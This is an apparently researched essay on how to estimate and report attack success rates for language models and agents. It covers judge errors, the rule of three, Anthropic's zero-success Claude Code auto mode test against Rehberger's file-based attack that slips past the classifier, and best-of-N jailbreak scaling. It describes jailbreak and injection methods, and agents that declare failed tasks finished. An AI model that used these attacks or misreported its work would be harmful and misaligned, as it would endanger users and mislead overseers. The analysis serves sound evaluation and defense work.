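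Review also works badly if an attack stops at the first response the judge flags. If that response is a false positive, nobody knows whether a later attempt would have succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal. Reviewers make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates, measured against human labels, show how often it disagrees with the labellers, who may be wrong.

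Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack, so that readers can see whether a gap between two systems' attack success rates might come from the judge's errors. This takes a lot of labelling. With ten systems and eight attacks, 100 labels for each combination would mean 8,000 labels. The error rates may also go out of date when a new attack produces unfamiliar responses, particularly if the attack uses a judge's scores to improve itself.

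### Correcting the rate statistically

Once the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round:

estimated true rate = (measured ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

This gives (46 − 16) ÷ (76 − 16) for system A and (60 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) for system B, both equal to 50%. Lee and colleagues combine this correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, with a margin of error that accounts for the limited number of human labels. In their simulations, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while uncorrected ones almost never did.

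A developer can also adjust the limit instead of the measured rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes. If the true failure rate must stay below 5%, and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, the measured rate must stay below 14%.

The correction is unreliable when successes are rare. In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, the estimate depends on knowing the 1% FPR very precisely. Even with 10,000 hand-labelled failures, the measured FPR would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the true rate.

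Using one set of error rates to correct the scores of two different models can also make a comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with answers to biology exam questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but an automated judge scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting with shared error rates widened the false gap to 33 points. Another method, which used separate labels for each model, identified the better model but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the judge is this poor, rather than looking for a formula that gives a better result.

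### Checking what an agent did

Tests of agents can often avoid judging text, because a program can check whether the agent transferred money or sent an email. In AgentDojo, a common prompt injection benchmark with simulated banking, travel and office tools, success depends on the final state of the environment and the record of the agent's tool calls (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026).

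The final state is much better evidence of whether an attack succeeded than the agent's own account. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) examined 79,853 failed runs of agents on ordinary business tasks. In 81% of them, the agent had made a change and declared the task finished, so a weaker check would have passed them. In a security test, such a check would count an attack as successful even if the agent had sent the money to an account other than the attacker's.

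A state check is reliable only if the simulation updates its state correctly. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a simulated medical records system that reports that an entry was saved when no record has changed. The scoring program reads the agent's message but does not check whether the entry exists.

The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a strict count requires the agent to carry out the attacker's action with the right details, while a relaxed count includes attempts with wrong or missing ones. Under the strict count, an agent that tries to pay the attacker but mistypes the account number counts as having resisted the attack. In the same experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under its default instructions, but the logs showed that it often held off on payments because details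 were missing. The researchers then told it to act without asking for clarification, so that a low rate would be less likely to reflect inaction.

Some harms, such as a misleading summary, leave no trace in the environment, so checking the environment can't detect them. For example, the 0.5% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition depends on the error rates of the model that judged whether the agent had hidden its action.

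## What zero successes in a test can establish

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default setting in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code had previously asked users to approve many of its actions, but in auto mode a classifier checks them instead and blocks those that look destructive or dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a prompt injection test in which the attack success rate was zero. Less than three weeks later, a security researcher published an attack that worked in most of his runs. Both results can be correct because they estimate different quantities.

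### The test and the attack

Anthropic commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, the contractor that also tested Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack succeeded if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible and harmful action such as leaking data or committing fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, or against two other Claude models. The attacks were able to work, since 42 of them (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's own coding agent. However, Trajectory Labs had optimised them against the older Claude Opus 4.7 rather than any of the models in the test.

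The zero is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. When Trajectory Labs ran Anthropic's latest models without added safeguards, the average ASR was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, another 2,160 attempts would produce no successes about 13% of the time, even if auto mode did nothing. In a separate study, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, so an attack that gets past the model can sometimes get past the classifier too.

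Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, wanted more independent confirmation of the result. He described an attack through a malicious software package and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack he had built to test whether the result of zero successes would hold. A user asks Claude Code to summarise a web page, which leads the agent to a folder containing files and a program. Claude rightly refuses to run the program and writes its own to read the files, but running its own program in that folder also runs code the attacker has hidden there. Each step looks harmless, and the classifier allows it.

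Rehberger reported success rates of 60% to 80% and warned that the sample was small. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs. Two configurations of a second version, in which the hidden code starts another copy of Claude Code, worked in three of five and four of five runs. In The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger calls these results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

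Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that real protection comes from restricting what the agent can reach. This matches Anthropic's original announcement, which said that auto mode does not eliminate risk.

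Two weeks before Rehberger's, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) described a quite different attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. It also succeeded, in six of ten trials, according to *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### The rule of three

A test with no successes doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Suppose the bakery repairs its chatbot and a new red team fails in all 100 attempts. If the true ASR were 1%, the chance of 100 failures would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it were 5%, the chance would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The test is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 5% but almost no evidence against a rate of 1%.

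The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, that rate satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound, which is 3% for the bakery's 100 attempts. The 95% means that if the true rate is above 3%, a test of this size will produce zero successes less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 3%, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the chatbot before the test.

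For Opus 5 in auto mode, the bound is 3 ÷ 720, or about 0.4%. This assumes the judge catches every success. If it caught only 90% of them, the bound on the true rate would rise to about 0.46%. So "0.00%" means at most "probably below 0.4%", and the two decimal places suggest a precision the test doesn't have.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

The 0.4% figure is also valid only if the 720 attempts were independent, but they were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. The ten runs share the same planted text and task, and differ only through randomness in the model's output. If the attack in each scenario either always works or never does, repeat runs add no information, and the test contains 72 separate pieces of evidence instead of 720. The rule of three then gives 3 ÷ 72, or about 4%.

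The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. Let *ρ* be the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With *m* runs per scenario, each run is correlated with *m* − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the measured rate by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative:

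effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 257 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4% |

A test without any successes can't show the correlation, because every run has the same outcome, but a similar test gives some idea of it. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, which also ran each scenario ten times, the 29 successes came from ten of the 110 scenarios. If the runs had been independent, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. The correlation was at least about 0.2, which is its value if those ten scenarios shared the successes as evenly as possible. If the correlation was also at least that high in the auto mode test, that test's bound would be at least 1.2%.

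Counting scenarios is simpler. The test's ASR@10 was zero out of 72 scenarios, and the 4% upper bound on it holds however strongly the ten runs are correlated. The bound also applies to the single-attempt rate, which can't be higher than the ASR@10. The same method gives an upper bound of about 2.3% for the zero successes in 129 browser scenarios that The Decoder reported.

Scenarios can be correlated too. If a red team builds 72 scenarios from 12 techniques, and a model that resists a technique in one scenario resists it in all of them, the effective sample size is 12 and the bound is about 22%. The rule of three would give 25%, but it is inaccurate for samples this small. Anthropic's announcement gives the number of scenarios but not the number of techniques.

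### Why the two results do not conflict

With so few runs, Rehberger's percentages are very uncertain. The exact 95% interval for three successes in five runs is 15% to 95%. At a true rate of 15%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 95%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For four successes in five, the interval is 28% to 99%. The data therefore can't show whether one version works better than another, or whether the attack works more than half the time.

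Three or more successes in five runs establish that the attack's success rate is much higher than 0.4%. If the rate were 0.4%, fewer than one in a million sets of five runs would have that many successes. Even at 4%, the chance would be below one in a thousand. Luck in either test can't explain the difference between their results.

The explanation is that the bound applies to new attacks of the kind that Trajectory Labs wrote, and Rehberger's attack was not of that kind. The argument from the zero to the safety of users has these steps:

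1. None of the 720 attempts succeeded.
2. The judge would have caught nearly all successes.
3. The 72 scenarios are a random sample of those that Trajectory Labs's way of writing attacks would produce.
4. Therefore, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 4% of new scenarios written in that way would succeed in ten attempts.
5. The attacks that users face are also a random sample of those scenarios. **This premise fails.**
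6. Therefore fewer than about 4% of the attacks that users face would succeed in ten attempts.

The first three premises are reasonable, although the third is doubtful if the scenarios share a few techniques. The fifth is false for any attacker who can choose which attack to use. An attacker can subscribe to Claude Code, try ideas in private, discard those that fail and then target as many people as possible with the one that works. The risk to victims depends on the success rate of that attack, even if such attacks are rare among all those a red team might write.

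Suppose a red team's method could produce 10,000 attack scenarios, of which one works 80% of the time and the others never work. The average ASR is 0.008%. A test of 72 scenarios chosen at random would have a more than 99% chance of missing the working scenario and reporting zero successes. An attacker who finds that scenario will succeed in four attempts out of five. Running each of the 72 scenarios a hundred times instead of ten would make their estimated success rates more precise but would not add the missing scenario to the test.

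Even a much larger test of prompt injections might not have included Rehberger's attack, because it may not be a classic prompt injection. In an update to a later post, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that it isn't one, since the model never follows instructions from the web page. The attacker arranges the files so that a sensible action has a harmful effect, which Willison calls a "confused environment attack".

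Rehberger's percentages don't predict how many users will suffer an attack either. They apply to a finished attack and don't count any earlier versions that failed, and the attack also requires a victim to send the agent to the attacker's page. Crosley accepts both results as true and argues that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. That seems right, since "None of 72 unseen scenarios succeeded in ten runs each" would have been just as favourable and much harder to misread.

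The zero also applies only to the version Trajectory Labs tested, the latest public release on 17 July. Crosley notes that releases in early September narrowed what auto mode approves by itself. Anthropic's release notes don't indicate whether the changes would stop Rehberger's attack, and the original test might now give a different result.

### Thousands of copies of the same attack

Automated tools let a developer test with far more attacks, but even a large collection may contain very few distinct ideas and miss others that an attacker could think of. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, suggests that when a vendor cites thousands of successful attacks, buyers should consider how many were really the same attack.

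*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests two tools that train an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks at least once and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B separately on each collection, a common way to harden an agent, and attacked the two resulting versions with three methods that were new to both.

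The larger collection of attacks, PISmith's, gave the weaker defence. The version trained on it fell to the most successful of the three methods in 47.5% of test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the version trained on RL-Hammer's. The researchers repeated the comparison with another form of training and another model, and PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases.

That result comes from only 40 test tasks. The main comparison is 19 broken tasks against 11, and the gaps in the other three cases are one or two tasks. Zorz adds that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model. The experiment shows that a much larger collection of attacks need not produce a better defence, but it is weak evidence that the larger collection was worse.

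The attacks themselves provide better evidence of repetition. He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, for example with a false claim that the user's task was already finished. They reduced these descriptions to a list of recurring strategies and rated how well the list explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept finding new strategies, its score should have risen as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine rounds. The researchers' own tool, which gets an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before, reached about 0.60.

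Both older tools already encouraged variety, but they did so by rewarding differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacking model earned this reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The problem may be common, since *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, observes that most earlier ones are designed for a high ASR and few queries, without making variety an explicit goal. The scores are approximate because they depend on a language model's ratings and a single family of unseen attacks.

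He et al. studied attacks used for training, but the same repetition would shrink the effective sample size of a test. Suppose an agent resists all 7,132 attacks in a collection. If the attacks are treated as independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 0.04%. If they are variations on ten strategies, and the agent either resists a strategy or doesn't, the effective sample size is ten and the bound is about 26%. Readers can't tell which bound applies when a report gives only the number of attacks. It would help to also report the number of distinct strategies and how many attacks use each.

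### Rare failures at scale

Many failures happen without an attacker, such as when a coding agent deletes the wrong folder or a chatbot answers an innocent question with dangerous advice. Ordinary users don't search for the inputs that cause such failures, so a sample of past use can be a fair guide to future use. But a very popular system gets far more use than any test can cover.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. If a bakery's chatbot gives a wrong answer about allergens once in 1,000 questions, a red team that asks 100 questions will probably see no mistake. At 10,000 questions a week, the bakery should expect ten wrong answers a week. By the rule of three, it takes three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million uses.

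The ASR applies only to inputs that contain an attack. Suppose a company's agents read a million web pages a day and one page in 10,000 contains an attack, which makes 100 attacks a day. The number that succeed depends on the ASR. At 0.4%, the company should expect about one successful attack every two or three days, and at 4%, four a day. If all the attackers copied one method that works 60% of the time, it should expect 60 a day.

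In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to learn more from a test than the rule of three allows. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that got a refusal in the test might have an elicitation probability of one in ten or one in a million. Both count as zero successes, but the first is much more worrying. The researchers estimate the probability by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

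They then use the highest probabilities in the test to forecast the highest ones in deployment. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the top end of many distributions takes one of a few standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, for which the highest scores follow a straight line:

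ln(share of queries that score above *ψ*) ≈ *aψ* + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to estimate the score that one query in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. Between these two groups, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The straight line implies that it shrinks by a third again with each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. The test would almost certainly have recorded no failures, but a deployment with 100,000 queries should include about one that gets a harmful answer once in every 60 tries.

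To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples of these queries and compared them with the rest. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten. The average error was a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were tiny. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

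An error of a factor of ten is large, but it may be acceptable when the alternative is a test with zero successes. A developer who learns that the highest elicitation probability in deployment will probably be between 0.1% and 10% knows that failures are likely and can act before release. The forecasts are sensitive to chance, though, because they depend on only ten queries. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which leaves out responses that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked them for a key term. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

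Jones and colleagues' method assumes that the queries in the test and in deployment come from the same distribution, an assumption that did not hold for auto mode. They describe the people misusing the model in their experiments as non-adaptive, and acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries to the model and that ordinary users may start using a model in new ways as it becomes more capable. As a partial remedy, they suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release, so that the forecasts reflect the queries users send. They simulated deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

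## Repeated attempts and best-of-N attacks

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. How fast the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the number of attempts depends on whether the model is slightly weak on every goal or very weak on a few, and the single-attempt rate isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

### From one attempt to many

Let *p* be the probability that one attempt achieves a particular goal. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The attacker needs only one success, so for that goal

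ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A test has many goals, and *p* differs between them. The ASR@*k* of the whole test is the average of the separate values:

ASR@*k* = average over all goals of [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]

Averaging *p* across goals before applying the formula gives a different answer, often a much higher one. For example, two systems can both have an ASR@1 of 1%. In system A, every goal has a *p* of 1%. In system B, the attack succeeds on every attempt for 1% of the goals and never succeeds for the rest.

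| Attempts per goal | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

If attempts are independent, any system with an ASR@1 of 1% has an ASR@100 no higher than system A's and no lower than system B's. The developer of system B can fix a short list of weak spots. System A has no such list, so its developer has to lower *p* everywhere or limit the number of attempts.

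Real systems fall between these extremes. Gray Swan's benchmark of strong prompt injections, which The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 4.5, gives attack success rates at three numbers of attempts, so the rates can be compared with both.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same *p* for every goal | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Same goals always fall | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

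Up to ten attempts, Opus 4.5 behaved much like system A. By 100 attempts, the attacks had achieved the easier goals but had still failed on over a third of all goals. Those remaining goals must have had a far lower *p* than the average.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. The defences differed in almost the same way as systems A and B. One, which tells the model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. The other, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker achieved 12 goals against the self-assessment and ten against the classifier. If each defence had had the same *p* for every goal, the counts would have been about 18 and 99. The classifier let through many more attempts, but most of them were repeats on goals the attacker had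 already achieved.

The difference between 12 and 10 is too small to show which defence is better. When an earlier version of the self-assessment test was repeated, the count fell from 15 to 8. Judged only by the single-attempt rates, 0.2% and 4.4%, the self-assessment would have looked 22 times as strong, but it had no visible advantage against an attacker with 100 attempts.

### Best-of-N jailbreaking

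*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) popularised the best-of-N attack, which tries up to *N* random variations of a request until one works. The researchers randomly changed letters and capitals in 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 variations of each to the leading models of the time. People then checked the responses that an automated judge had flagged, which was important because the judge had up to 10,000 chances to make a mistake on each request.

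Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when given each once in its original wording. With up to 10,000 variations of each request, the attack success rate was 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate had already reached 41% after 100 variations.

The 0.6% comes from unaltered requests, so it is not the attack's ASR@1. The rise to 78% therefore combines the effect of altering the text with the effect of trying again. To separate them, Hughes and colleagues also sent the unaltered requests 500 times. On GPT-4o, 500 variations had a 56% success rate, about 22 times that of 500 plain repetitions.

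The researchers also sent successful variations again, and these worked only about 20% of the time. So a developer who tries a reported jailbreak once and sees a refusal has learned little. Ten tries would reproduce the jailbreak 89% of the time if every successful variation had a 20% chance of working on each try, but they would do little better than one try if a fifth of the variations always worked and the others had been flukes.

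For most of the models, the ASR rose along a regular curve:

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

The equation is a power law, so each tenfold increase in *N* multiplies the left-hand side by the same factor. The constants *a* and *b* differ between models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates of 41% at 100 variations and 78% at 10,000 correspond to a *b* of about 0.28. A curve through both points gives 62% at 1,000 variations and would reach about 88% at 100,000.

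A law like this could let a tester estimate the success rate of a long attack from far fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the final rate, which for text was the rate at 10,000. Their forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 across text, images and audio. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final ASRs, so a tester relying on them would underestimate how vulnerable those models are.

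### Later models and safeguards

Simple disguises now succeed much less often on a single attempt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tried six fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play, on each of 7,826 goals. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of 46,956 attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5.

Those rates come from one attempt per disguise, so they leave a wide range of possible success rates for a persistent attacker. If every goal had a *p* of 0.17%, 1,000 independent attempts on each would break 82% of them, but if the same few goals fell every time and the others never did, the rate would stay at 0.17%. The study is good evidence that a casual user with an old trick will fail, but it doesn't show what 10,000 random variations would achieve against the same models.

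Zhang and colleagues ran the original best-of-N attack with 100 variations per goal on smaller, openly available models. Without a defence, it achieved 89% of goals on Llama 3.1 8B and 62% on Gemma 2 9B. With the self-assessment defence, the rates fell to 3% and zero. When the researchers replaced the random spelling changes with a different disguise, the attack achieved 67% of goals on Llama and 15% on Gemma against the same defence with 100 tries per goal, although only 24% and 1% produced an answer with usable detail. A low ASR@100 against one family of variations is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence works against another.

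Repeated attempts on agents also show that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, attacks on the system without safeguards had still failed in about a fifth of scenarios after 200 attempts. The single-attempt success rate was high enough that, if *p* were the same in every scenario, attacks would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them by then.

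Published attack success rates don't always show the effect of repeated attempts, even when the attacker gets many. Anthropic tested browser agents with an internal "Best-of-N" attacker, which had 100 attempts at each test environment. With improved safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 1.4%, down from 8.0% for the model alone. This is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the share of environments could be anywhere from 1.4% to about 76%.

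Few developers publish enough to narrow such a range. VentureBeat compared the safety documents available from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score.

### How exponential decay becomes a power law

The power law is surprising because failures decline far more slowly under it than the formula for a single goal predicts. The probability that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which shrinks exponentially. When *p* is 1%, this probability is 37% after 100 attempts, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000.

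Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed how both can be true in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and confirmed that each request followed the exponential formula. The power law appeared only in the average over requests, because some requests had an extremely small *p*, and attempts on them kept failing long after attempts on the others had succeeded.

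In a hypothetical test, half of the goals have a *p* of 10%, a quarter have 1%, an eighth have 0.1%, and so on, with each tier half as large as the one before and its *p* a tenth as high. After 30 attempts per goal, the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of the easiest tier, and 45% of all goals remain. After 300, the attacker has also succeeded on nearly all of the second tier, and 23% remain. After 3,000, 11% remain. The share of remaining goals halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, although each individual goal's chance of remaining falls exponentially.

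Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if the density of goals near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. An attack's long-run behaviour therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest goals, which are the ones ordinary tests measure least well. A test with 100 attempts per goal will usually record zero successes whether a goal's *p* is one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

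The theory also explains an exception in the original data, where the ASR on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law would allow. The attack succeeded on all 159 requests within the attempts available, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average.

### Forecasting from a small test

For any *k* up to the number of attempts in the test, ASR@*k* can be calculated directly from the results. The bakery's red team made five attempts at each recipe, so ASR@2 is the chance that two of those five, picked at random, include at least one success. Averaged over the 20 recipes, this is 17.5%. Estimating ASR@*k* for more than five attempts requires extrapolation, which is difficult because no attempt succeeded on 14 of the recipes. Assuming that *p* is zero for those recipes would keep the ASR at 30% however many attempts were made.

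Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by assuming a shape for the distribution of *p* over goals. They use the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose density is proportional to

*p*^(*α* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*β* − 1)

The average of *p*, and so the ASR@1, is *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*). When *α* is below 1, the goals crowd towards zero. For large *N*, the model predicts

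ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*) ÷ Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The bracketed term is constant, so *α* alone determines how fast the share of remaining goals falls, as *b* did for Schaeffer and colleagues. Feng and colleagues use *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the bracketed term is about 1.69, and each tenfold increase in attempts divides the share of remaining goals by about 2.5.

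| Attempts per goal | Beta model, *α* = 0.4, *β* = 4 | Same *p* for every goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

In Feng and colleagues' formula, a larger *α* makes the ASR approach 100% sooner. They mistakenly state the opposite when discussing how many attempts an attacker needs.

The method takes *n* attempts at each goal, finds the *α* and *β* that best explain the numbers of successes, and extends the curve from the measured ASR@*n*:

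ASR@*N* ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n* ÷ *N*)^*α*

This would put the ASR@1000 for Opus 4.5 at about 79% if applied roughly to the model's three rates, with an *α* of 0.25 taken from the step between ten and 100 attempts.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three attacks, two models and two judges, forecasting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per goal. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points. The simpler approach, which takes each goal's observed success rate as its true *p*, was off by 12.04 points because it assumes that any goal with no success in the first 100 attempts will never succeed. For random text changes against GPT-4.1 mini, the true rate was 93%, while the Beta model predicted 89% and the simpler approach predicted 77%.

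An average error of 1.66 points is impressive, but several of the true rates were above 97%, where a forecast is unlikely to miss by much. The largest error was about six points. All the forecasts were for only ten times as many attempts as the data covered, and the fitted values apply to one combination of goals, attack, model and judge.

The same experiments compared two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini: ADV-LLM, a model trained to write strings of text that weaken refusals, and the random text changes from the original best-of-N attack. ADV-LLM had the higher ASR@1, but random changes overtook it at 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts, random changes had reached 93% and ADV-LLM 75%. This is probably because ADV-LLM's successes were more concentrated on certain goals, so many of its further attempts went to goals it had already achieved. A red team would therefore choose a different attack depending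 on whether it compared them at one attempt or at 1,000, and a developer might choose different defences.

The Beta distribution doesn't always fit. Zhang and colleagues tried a modified version that allows some goals to be impossible, and it didn't match even the data they had fitted it to. On Llama 3.1 8B it gave a success rate of 55% at 100 attempts, where they had measured 67%. Attacks succeeded on nearly every attempt for some goals but only rarely for a long tail of others, and a single Beta curve could not represent both groups. They declined to forecast beyond 100 attempts. Any such forecast should first be checked against the attempts already made, because there is no reason to trust a curve's prediction for the next 10,000 if it doesn't fit those.

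### The dispute over larger numbers of attempts

Researchers disagree about what happens far beyond the tested range. The Beta model implies that a power law continues indefinitely with the same exponent. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law itself. In their formula, the share of goals still standing after *k* attempts is approximately

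1 − ASR@*k* ≈ *C* × *k*^(−*ν*) × e^(−*μk*)

The first two terms form a power law. The last term is exponential, and it eventually dominates if *μ* is above zero, which happens when even the safest goal has some minimum chance of a harmful answer. After enough attempts, the attacker then succeeds quickly on the remaining goals. If some goals come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, *μ* is zero and the power law continues.

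Halder and colleagues found the slow pattern when they sent plain requests to Llama and OLMo models, and the faster one when they added strings of text optimised to weaken refusals. They call these strings prompt injections, but they are jailbreaks, because the user adds them. Under attack, the results for Llama 3.2 3B departed sharply from a power law, while those for a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one.

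*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects both the fixed exponent and this explanation of the crossover. Its model borrows from the physics of particles escaping over barriers. Each goal has a basic barrier, and each random variation of the request adds another barrier of random height. Averaging over variations gives each goal an effective barrier *E*, and a single attempt succeeds with probability e^(−*E*). In Biroli's data, *E* roughly follows a bell curve across goals. This leaves fewer extremely hard goals than a power law requires, so the exponent rises slowly as the attacker keeps trying. Biroli measured an exponent of about 0.1 after two attempts and above 2 after several hundred, with no sign of levelling off.

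On this account, the exponential crossover comes from the size of the test. Every finite list of goals has a hardest one. Once attacks have almost certainly succeeded on all the others, the curve reflects only that goal, which follows the exponential formula like any other. Biroli checked this by drawing smaller lists at random from his 400 prompts, and the crossover came later in longer lists, as expected if list length causes it. The Llama 3 8B result is also consistent with this explanation, since the model's curve departed from the power law in a test where attacks succeeded on every request.

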